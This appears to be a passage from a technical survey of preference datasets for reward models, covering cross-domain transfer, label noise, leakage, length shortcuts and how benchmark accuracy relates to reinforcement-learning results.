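| Trained on | Pairs in training split | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
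| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

A second language model, Qwen3-8B, gave accuracies within four points of these in every cell.

On every test in the helpfulness table, the model trained on the matching dataset scores highest. The loss from training on a different dataset is easiest to see within a column. For example, a model trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3 loses more than one trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Anthropic Helpful, even though its score is higher (67.8% versus 64.7%). The losses are 11.6 and 8.0 points, because the models trained on the matching datasets score 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful.

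In the harmlessness table, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF surprisingly scores worst of the three on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test, seven points behind the model trained on RAIL. The test has 1,222 pairs, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Nor can a larger training set, since RAIL is the smallest dataset. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are noisier than its test labels, or three passes through the data were too many.

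A model trained on Anthropic Harmless without the helpfulness pairs also does well on the PKU-SafeRLHF test. This fits the idea that mixing the two parts of HH-RLHF hurt safety performance in the earlier experiment, though the two experiments used different tests and language models.

Training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across both language models and all 24 such combinations of training and test datasets. The drop was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0). Without the unusual PKU-SafeRLHF column, the harmlessness figure would be 5.9. The 2.0 figure does not show that people agree more about harm than about help.

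Response length may account for some of the transfer. In the harmlessness datasets, the preferred response is usually the shorter one (it is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs), so learning to favour short responses on one dataset would help a reward model on the others. In the helpfulness datasets, the preferred response is somewhat more often the longer one, but typical length differs greatly, from 56 tokens for preferred responses in Anthropic Helpful to 389 in HelpSteer3.

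Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and preference criteria all change together in their tests, and the number of training pairs changes too. The reported variation between repeated runs also deserves caution, because 46 of the 108 standard deviations in the helpfulness half of the results are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is hard to explain if each comes from separate runs. The large gaps in the matrix don't depend on these figures, but small ones might.

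### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In the main experiment, Le and colleagues split each training set in half. A small model, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned from the original labels in one half. It then relabelled the other half with probabilities, and a larger model from the same family learned only from those new labels.

This imitates people supervising a system more capable than themselves. It also tests the effect of noisy labels, and the results resemble those from random flipping. The small Llama models ranked only 69% to 75% of helpfulness pairs correctly on their own datasets, so their labels must have contained many errors. Yet across both families and all six datasets, the larger models finished 1.0 point behind those trained on the original labels.

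On other datasets, learning from the weaker model lost an extra 1.15 points on average, much less than the 5.2 points lost by switching datasets. For these six datasets, at least, the source of the pairs mattered more than whether a small model had replaced the original labels.

Researchers often summarise such experiments as the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with original labels} - \text{teacher accuracy}}$$

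The student is the larger model and the teacher the smaller one. A PGR (performance gap recovered) of 100% means that the student did as well as it would have with the original labels. With Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the teacher scored 87.97% and the model trained on original labels scored 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points, or about one test pair in 1,222. Dividing by this gap gives a PGR of 1,025% for a student that scored 88.79%, only 0.82 points above the teacher, and about 2,760% for another that scored 90.18%. These PGR values are almost useless for judging the size of the improvement, so the differences in accuracy are a better guide.

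To improve transfer, Le and colleagues also penalise the student during training when its internal representation of a response moves too far from that of the original language model. This reduced the extra loss on other datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it did not help everywhere. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still did worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. The penalty can also do little about the 5.2 points, which remain even with the original labels.

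### HelpSteer3's headline results by subset

HelpSteer3-Preference allows a comparison within a single project. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on only the Multilingual subset and another on the General, STEM and Code subsets together. They report that the first scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and the second scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct from incorrect answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

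Both models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The paper presents the results as gains of about ten points over the best earlier reward models, but a good part of that comes from the newer language model. An older NVIDIA reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, while Llama-3.3 trained on the same dataset scored 77.3%. The new data added at most another 5.1 points.

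| Training subset | Samples | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 71.4 |

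Adding more subsets did not reliably help. A model trained on all four scored lower on RM-Bench than one trained on Multilingual alone, which has a fifth as many samples. Training on STEM, the smallest subset, worked better than training on General, the largest.

The Multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench comes from the "hard" comparisons, in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. It has little to do with languages, since the benchmark is in English. When both responses were concise, the Multilingual model and the English one (General, STEM and Code) each ranked about 85% of pairs correctly. When the correct response was concise and the wrong one was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the Multilingual model's only to 78.3%. The Code-only model scored close to chance on hard comparisons, as one would expect, since the preferred responses in its training subset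 are 19% longer on average.

Training on Code also gave the lowest score on JudgeBench's coding section, but this is very weak evidence. Every coding figure in the table is a multiple of 1/42, so the section probably has 42 pairs, and the gap between 54.8% and 59.5% is two pairs. The overall JudgeBench figures are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, so each has a sampling error of about five points.

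Wang and colleagues then used three reward models to train chatbots, and the order changed.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | WildBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting chatbot) | – | 62.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

Arena Hard and WildBench use difficult requests from real users, with language models as judges. The best reward model on RM-Bench produced the weakest of the three trained chatbots. The prompts may be part of the reason. The team trained each chatbot on prompts from its reward model's dataset, so the Multilingual chatbot trained on prompts in languages other than English. The judges may also give higher scores to the longer answers that the English reward model favours.

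The coding scores offer some support for domain data. The chatbot trained with the English reward model beat the one trained with the older NVIDIA model by 4.4 points on coding, compared with 1.4 on creative tasks and almost nothing on planning. This is consistent with a benefit from adding the Code subset, although the older reward model also started from an older version of Llama.

None of these runs isolates the value of specialist labels, because the questions change along with the annotators. To measure what the software engineers contributed to the Code subset, someone would have to train two reward models on the same code pairs, one with the engineers' labels and one with labels from ordinary annotators.

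### A reward built from seven scores

Many projects can't afford thousands of specialist labels. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Nath, Siledar et al., 2024) used only 940, in a dataset called OpinPref that covers summaries of product reviews for online shops. Domain experts read a product's reviews and two summaries, then chose the better summary. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.63.

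An ordinary reward model has to discover from the text what makes a summary good. Nath and colleagues instead asked experts at an e-commerce company to name the relevant qualities, and settled on seven:

- coverage of the product features that reviewers mention
- coverage of their opinions
- faithfulness to those opinions
- relevance
- conciseness
- absence of invented content
- correct language

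The language model Mistral-7B scores a summary on each quality. A small neural network then turns the seven scores into a reward, and only this network learns from the experts' choices. If it were a simple weighted sum, the difference between two summaries' rewards would be

$$r(A) - r(B) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,\big(v_i(A) - v_i(B)\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the score on quality $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The Bradley–Terry loss would then have seven weights to estimate from 940 comparisons, or 134 comparisons per weight. The real network has more parameters than that, but still far fewer than a language model.

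Nath and colleagues trained the same summariser, BART-Large, in several ways to see what the comparisons add. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on two revised versions of an Amazon benchmark. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording follows that of a reference summary.

| Training | Amazon-R | Amazon-RDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 18.07 | 17.63 |
| Plus a reward that averages the seven scores | 18.81 | 18.36 |
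| Plus the reward learned from OpinPref | 19.23 | 18.84 |
| Direct preference optimization on OpinPref | 15.03 | 14.86 |

The experts' comparisons improved on plain averaging by less than half a point. The original benchmark covers only 32 products, so a difference that small could be chance. Most of the gain over the examples came from the seven qualities, which needed no preference labels.

Averaging treats all seven as equally important, whereas the learned reward gave the most weight to invented content, which the annotators reported as their main reason for rejecting summaries. Summaries from the model trained with the learned reward scored 4.07 for absence of invented content, compared with 3.09 under averaging. But Mistral-7B also gave the scores used in training, so the summariser may partly have learned to write text that Mistral-7B scores highly. Human judges preferred the new summaries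 to those of the best earlier system 68% of the time, which is some independent evidence of improvement.

Nath and colleagues say the method needs 21 times less preference data. They get this figure by comparing their 940 pairs with the roughly 20,000 in the smallest public preference dataset they knew of, which covers a different task. They did not train an ordinary reward model on review summaries with either amount of data. The poor result for direct preference optimization suggests that 940 pairs are too few to learn from the text directly, but that method also skips the reward model. A legal or medical team would need to repeat the comparison, but would first have to find a model that can reliably score the qualities the team cares about.

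### Borrowing preferences from another domain

When the target domain has no labels, a developer can still collect unlabelled text from it. DIAL, a method from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), combines such text with preference pairs from a source domain.

A language model turns each prompt and response into an internal representation, which feeds two added output layers. One is the usual reward layer, trained on the source pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other, a critic, is trained to score source texts as far above target texts as possible, on average. The gap between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the two sets of representations are. At the same time, the language model is trained to shrink this gap. If training succeeds, the representations no longer show which domain a text came from,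 and a reward learned on source pairs should also work in the target domain.

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

Here $W$ is the distance between the domains, and $K$ limits how sharply the reward can change as its input changes. The bound assumes that both domains share one true reward function. This assumption fails in DSP, where the Academy and Business data contain the same answers with different preferences. $W$ would be near zero, but a perfect Academy model would still rank many Business pairs wrongly.

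DIAL was tested in four settings with Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The figures are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal to informal Reddit posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
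| Ten labelled safety pairs to the whole dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Fragments of arguments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as a model trained on labels in the target language. However, the data came from three SHP subreddits, and the target-language versions were machine translations. The "Korean" preferences are Reddit readers' votes on the English text, so the assumption of a shared reward function holds by design, but Korean speakers might prefer different answers.

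The formal posts were also rewritten Reddit text. In the safety test, a model with target labels made no mistakes, so the preferred responses must have been easy to recognise.

The essays come closest to a real change of domain, because people scored both the fragments and the full essays. DIAL closed only 14% of the gap to a model trained on target labels there, and a simpler method, training the model to reproduce the preferred source responses, did slightly better (0.562). DIAL seems to work well when the wording changes but the standard of quality stays the same. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) instead learns one reward model from several source domains.

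### Quantity, relevance and noise

How far these experiments can explain a difference in accuracy depends on what else changed with the dataset.

| Experiment | Deliberate change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, subsets of a dataset | Number of pairs | None |
| Shen and colleagues, flipped labels | Share of wrong labels | None |
| Le and colleagues, original labels | Training dataset | Subject, responses, annotators, label rules, number of pairs |
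| Wang and colleagues, subsets | Subject and annotators' qualifications | Number of pairs, and for some subsets the instructions, prompt source or company |
| Nath and colleagues, learned reward or averaging | Use of 940 comparisons | None, but only one task |
| Wu and Choudhury, translated posts | Use of unlabelled target text | None, but the preferences stayed the same |

For the general datasets that Shen and colleagues tested, the first 10% to 25% of pairs can provide most of the accuracy, and a developer with more pairs than needed can tolerate many random labelling errors. It is unknown whether this holds for a few thousand pairs labelled by lawyers or physicians, because a small dataset has no surplus pairs to compensate for the errors.

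The evidence that relevance helps is weaker. Training on the same dataset as the test usually helps, but the training and test pairs then also share annotators, response models and typical length. Where only the subject matched, as with the Code subset on coding tests or the legal pairs on LegalRewardBench, the advantage was small or absent. General pairs can also help, since training on HH-RLHF first raised accuracy on all four DSP domains.

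## How to make a fair comparison across domains

Suppose a reward model ranks 78% of legal pairs correctly but only 68% of creative writing pairs. These figures are not enough to conclude that the legal dataset is better, that creative writing is harder to judge, or that the developer should add specialist writing pairs to the training data. Each of these claims needs its own experiment.

### Three questions and their experiments

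| Question | What changes | What stays the same | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dataset trains the better reward model? | Training dataset | Starting language model, number of pairs, tuning effort, test pairs | Accuracy on the same test pairs |
| Which domain is harder to judge? | Subject of the prompts | Response models, instructions, labels per pair, selection rules | Agreement before filtering, and accuracy corrected for label noise |
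| Does domain data add anything to general data? | Share of domain pairs in the training data | Total number of pairs, starting model, test pairs | Accuracy on domain pairs and on general pairs |

Which dataset is better can depend on the test. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public mixes of preference data, Skywork and Tulu. The Skywork mix worked better for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, while the Tulu mix worked better for factual accuracy. On maths, the starting model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

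A domain can be harder to judge for people or for models. Agreement between annotators measures how much people differ, and corrected accuracy measures how well a particular reward model predicts what most of them would choose. A model trained on far more code than law may do badly on legal pairs for that reason alone, so the comparison needs several reward models from different families.

To test whether domain data adds anything, a developer has to separate the effect of its subject matter from the effect of having more preference pairs. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model scored 60.0 on RewardBench 2 when trained on the Tulu mix, 65.6 on the Skywork mix and 67.9 on both, with the same starting model, learning rate and single pass through the data. The combination presumably contains more pairs, so its 2.3-point lead over Skywork alone could come from quantity or from variety.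 Someone who adds 5,000 medical pairs to 20,000 general ones should therefore compare the resulting model with one trained on 25,000 general pairs, as well as with one trained on the original 20,000.

### What Bradley–Terry scores leave undetermined

A reward model might give legal answers an average score of 2.1 and stories an average of 0.4. This doesn't mean that the legal answers are better. Take any reward model and add an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

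$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the added amount cancels:

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

A developer could add 5 to every legal score and subtract 5 from every story's score without changing any predicted probability, the loss or the pairwise accuracy, so the preference pairs provide no evidence against the change.

Statisticians who rank a fixed list of items face a simpler version of this problem and solve it by adding a constraint. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, which gives the smallest total variance. Applying that constraint in each domain would only force the two averages to be equal.

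*ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about domains. A dataset that compares poems only with poems and programs only with programs provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. A reward model uses one network for all prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory doesn't carry over directly for this reason. The network will assign some value of $c(x)$ to each prompt, but the labels provide no evidence about whether that value is right.

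Score differences within a pair are more meaningful, but label noise shrinks them, as in the label-flipping experiments. A difference of 2.20 would fall to 1.82 if 5% of the labels were flipped and to 1.05 if 20% were. Small score differences in a domain can therefore mean that the responses are close in quality or that the labels are unreliable.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a more general result. It models the log-odds that an annotator prefers A as

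$$\ell = \beta\,(v_A - v_B) + \eta$$

where $v$ is the quality of a response, $\beta$ is the annotator's attention to quality, and $\eta$ is a default, meaning a lean towards one response whatever its quality. Log-odds of 1 would fit all of these cases:

- A is better by 1, attention is 1 and there is no default.
- A is better by 2, attention is 0.25 and the default towards A is 0.5.
- B is better by 1, attention is 0.5 and the default towards A is 1.5, perhaps because A is longer.

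Collecting more labels of the same kind would make the log-odds estimate more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Showing the responses in random order removes bias towards the first response, but not towards the longer one. Researchers could learn more by giving the same annotators extra time on a few hundred pairs and checking whether their choices change.

### Correcting accuracy for label noise

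Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on $c(x)$, but it does depend on how many test labels are wrong. Solving the error model behind the accuracy ceiling for the reward model's true accuracy $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

where $m$ is measured accuracy and $e$ is the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 5% of the legal labels and 20% of the writing labels are wrong:

$$a_{\text{legal}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.05}{0.90} = 0.81, \qquad a_{\text{writing}} = \frac{0.68 - 0.20}{0.60} = 0.80$$

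The ten-point gap shrinks to about one point. The correction also makes the result less certain, especially where the labels are noisy.

| | Legal | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 78% | 68% |
| Corrected accuracy | 81% | 80% |
| 95% range from testing on 1,000 pairs | 78–84% | 75–85% |
| 95% range from estimating noise on 200 pairs | 80–83% | 76–87% |
| Corrected accuracy if all disagreement comes from coin-toss pairs | 85% | 100% |

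In the writing domain, dividing by 0.60 makes the sampling error two thirds larger. The noise rate is also an estimate. A rate of 20% means that two annotators agree on 68% of pairs. If a team measures this agreement on 200 pairs labelled twice, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to 74%, which corresponds to a noise rate of 15% to 26%. With both sources of error included, the corrected accuracy for writing is 80%, plus or minus about seven points.

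The last row of the table drops the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Two writing annotators would also agree 68% of the time if they always agreed on 36% of the pairs (the decidable ones) and tossed a coin on the other 64%. A reward model would match half of the coin tosses by luck, which accounts for 32 points of its 68% accuracy. The other 36 points come from ranking every decidable pair correctly. For law, the same reasoning gives 85% of decidable pairs, so writing would now look easier than law. The truth is probably between these two extremes, and a few hundred pairs with four or five labels each would help to estimate where.

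The correction also assumes that the reward model and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. If both favour long answers, they will often be wrong together, and the corrected figure will be too high. It can even exceed 100%. Measured accuracy of 85% with 20% noise would give 108%, which means that either the noise estimate is wrong or the model has learned the annotators' errors.

### Holding everything else constant

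Small changes in training settings can affect a reward model's score more than the choice between two datasets. When Malik and colleagues trained one starting model on the Tulu mix, its average score ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The best run on the Skywork mix scored 66.7, only 3.2 points above the best on Tulu. The same settings might suit one dataset and not the other, so each dataset should get the same number of tuning attempts. Scores also depend on the starting model. On the combined data with the same settings, a Tulu model scored 67.9, while two runs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.9 and 72.9.

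The same models should write the responses in each domain. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models built on a given base model ranked that model's responses higher than other reward models did. If Llama models wrote most of the preferred legal answers and Qwen models most of the preferred stories, a reward model built on Llama could look better at law than it is.

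The way a team produces bad responses also affects difficulty. While building the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made on their own than with errors the team had asked them to make. The benchmark's domains differ in how the bad responses were produced, so we can't rank the domains by difficulty from their scores. The top model scored 98.4% on staying on topic, where the team induced the bad responses by rewriting the prompts, and 66.3% on following precise instructions, where the language models failed on their own.

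A team can match difficulty across domains by taking responses from the same language models in every domain and setting no minimum difference in quality between paired responses. Matching pairs by how often annotators agree would remove differences in agreement, which are part of what the comparison should measure.

Every group of annotators should label the same pairs, so that differences between annotators can be separated from differences between subjects. Lawyers, programmers and general annotators might each label the same 300 legal and 300 code pairs. If all three groups agree less on the legal pairs than on the code pairs, the legal pairs are probably harder. If only the programmers agree less on the legal pairs, they may just lack legal knowledge. All groups need the same answer options and the same rule for ties, because changing the tie rule alone can change kappa considerably.

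Confidence intervals should come from resampling prompts rather than individual pairs. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each prompt, and a reward model that misunderstands the prompt may get most of them wrong. In the extreme case where it gets all nine right or all nine wrong, 9,000 comparisons contain no more information than 1,000 prompts, and an interval that treats them as independent is three times too narrow. The resampling takes four steps:

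1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep all the comparisons that belong to each drawn prompt.
3. Recalculate the accuracy, or the difference between two reward models on the same drawn prompts.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

If the comparison corrects for noise, each repetition should also redraw the pairs that annotators labelled twice, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the noise estimate.

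A transfer matrix can then show the results, with one row for each reward model and one column each for the general, legal and writing tests. Separate models could be trained on 20,000 general pairs, 20,000 legal pairs, 20,000 writing pairs, and each mix of 10,000 general pairs with 10,000 legal or writing pairs. Legal data is useful to a developer of legal tools if the model trained on the legal mix scores higher than the general model on the legal test without scoring much lower on the general test.

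Le and colleagues measure this kind of trade-off with a "net transfer score", which is a model's gain on another domain minus any loss on the domain it was trained on, both measured against a weaker model. One method they tested gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, which it was trained on, for a net score of −5.72. A point lost in one domain counts the same as a point gained in another, which a hospital or a law firm might not accept.

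### Shared sources and leakage

Training on the test pairs gives a reward model an unfair advantage, or sometimes a disadvantage. *ClinAlign* draws its medical pairs partly from HelpSteer3-Preference and partly from Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 may have seen some of the same prompts and responses with their original labels, so testing it on these pairs wouldn't show how it handles unfamiliar medical questions.

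This leakage could lower the model's score, because a model that had memorised every original label would match a physician on only 60% to 64% of pairs. Most of the medical pairs probably come from Chatbot Arena, whose votes developers also use to train reward models, so the risk extends to models that weren't trained on HelpSteer3.

Two datasets can contain the same prompts with different response pairs. HelpSteer3, for example, takes its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, which other projects also use. If a Python question appears in both training and test data with different responses, the reward model may have learned from the training pair what a good answer looks like. Splitting one dataset at random can cause the same problem. In SHP, pairs from the same Reddit post can share a comment, so that comment could appear in both training and test data. All pairs from a prompt should go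 into the same split.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations and checked all of the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used language model tests. Existing reward models were therefore unlikely to have trained on those prompts, but the protection weakened once the team published them. The team also found that scores on RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for its own, perhaps because those developers had tuned their models to the original.

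A search for exact matches misses paraphrases and lightly edited prompts, so a leakage check should also look for long shared word sequences and similar meanings. Reporting accuracy with and without the overlapping pairs would show how much the leakage affects it.

### Shortcuts in preference data

A reward model can also score well by learning a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the preferred response in the training data but isn't what the annotators wanted. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) studied length, tone and sycophancy together. On RM-Bench, the scores of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy.

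Their method, PRISM, first measures possible shortcuts in each response. A program counts characters and calculates the share of distinct words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Training then changes in two ways:

- When two responses are alike in these features, the loss demands a larger score difference. The reward model has to work harder on pairs where the shortcuts can't help.
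- The loss also penalises any correlation between the scores and the features within each batch of training examples.

PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench. The paper reports a score of 83.6 for a plain Bradley–Terry model built on the same base model, but that model's four category scores average 84.7, so the gain is closer to three points than four. The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero.

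Even with the correlations removed, PRISM ranked only 46.9% of pairs correctly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. That is below chance and barely better than a comparable Skywork model. PRISM may have relied on headings and lists, which were not among the features Ye and colleagues describe.

A shortcut in one domain can be a valid criterion in another. The features that GPT-4o rated also included creativity and helpfulness. A reward model for fiction should reward creativity, so penalising the correlation between creativity and reward would remove part of what the annotators meant to teach it. The people who define a domain's labelling criteria should therefore also decide which features count as shortcuts.

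A shortcut, such as favoring longer responses, can make a reward model's accuracy differ between domains even when the model is equally good at both. Suppose that in both domains it is right on 80% of pairs in which the preferred response is longer and 50% of the rest. If the preferred response is longer in 70% of legal pairs and 50% of writing pairs, the model will score 71% on law and 65% on writing. Always choosing the longer response would score 70% and 50%. Every comparison should report this length-only baseline, along with the model's accuracy on pairs in which the preferred response is longer and on the rest.

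### From pairwise accuracy to a better language model

Even a fair comparison of accuracies may pick the wrong dataset if the reward model will be used to train a language model. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's success in two uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Only the ties domain has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these prompts, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

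The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. A Tulu model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, and 113 reward models each picked from them. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The maths score predicted results on maths and coding tasks especially well, so scores for individual domains can be informative. However, RewardBench 2 deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that it mattered less which answer was picked. The correlation could be lower for the models developers use today.

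The other use is reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base and matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
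| Tulu base, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models. Among the nine good ones with a Tulu base and matching prompts, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the result. The three with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst language models. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and final result is −0.72 across the other 14.

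Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. The mismatch in their experiment was small because the Tulu and Llama Instruct models both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. The evidence covers only one language model and three mismatched reward models, although the pattern also appeared with other benchmarks. A team that compares legal and general preference data through reinforcement learning should build both reward models from the language model it plans to train. Otherwise, a poor result may come from the mismatch between models rather than from the legal pairs.

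*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) offers a theory of why accuracy predicts so little. In reinforcement learning, a response generally becomes more likely only if its score is above the average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 2.0 and the reward model gives the better of two responses 0.5 and the worse one 0.9. Pairwise accuracy counts this as an error, but training will make neither response more likely, so the error usually does little harm.

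Some reward model errors can even help training. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the language model writes the mediocre answer much more often at the start, training will concentrate on it and may take a long time to find the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this delay.

Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that does not count a ranking error when the rejected response scores below the prompt's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model to stand in for true human preferences. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was sometimes negative. They found similar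 trends when they used a GPT model to judge the answers instead of the stand-in reward model.

Other recent results are consistent with this weak relationship. *R-Align* (2026) used two generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same Qwen3-8B chatbot. The chatbot kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, even though its reward kept rising. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the chatbot, so this may be another effect of lineage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better chatbot, and that the effect depended on the task. Using a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on a maths competition by about 3%, but results on coding tests stayed within 1% across reward models.

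*Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, the highest of the three benchmarks it compared. All of its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be chance, so the figures can't show which benchmark best predicts those results.

Pairwise accuracy is a reasonable way to reject bad preference data and to choose a reward model for best-of-N sampling. To choose between two good datasets for reinforcement learning, a developer needs to train a language model with each and have people from the domain judge the models' answers.

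### What a dataset's documentation must state

Most of these comparisons are impossible without information that only a dataset's creators have. Shen and colleagues recommend that they report how much accuracy the full dataset adds over 10% to 25% of it, how well it tolerates flipped labels, and the resulting calibration error. The documentation should also state:

- where and when the team collected the prompts, and which other datasets use the same source
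- which models or people wrote the responses, and how often each one's responses were preferred
- the annotators' qualifications, locations and pay, and their full instructions
- the options they had, including ties, and how the team turned their choices into labels
- every individual label, including those the team later removed
- agreement before filtering, with the formula and the number of pairs
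- each filtering rule and how many pairs it removed
- the length of preferred and rejected responses, and the accuracy of always choosing the longer one
- how the team split the data by prompt and checked for overlap with common training sets and benchmarks
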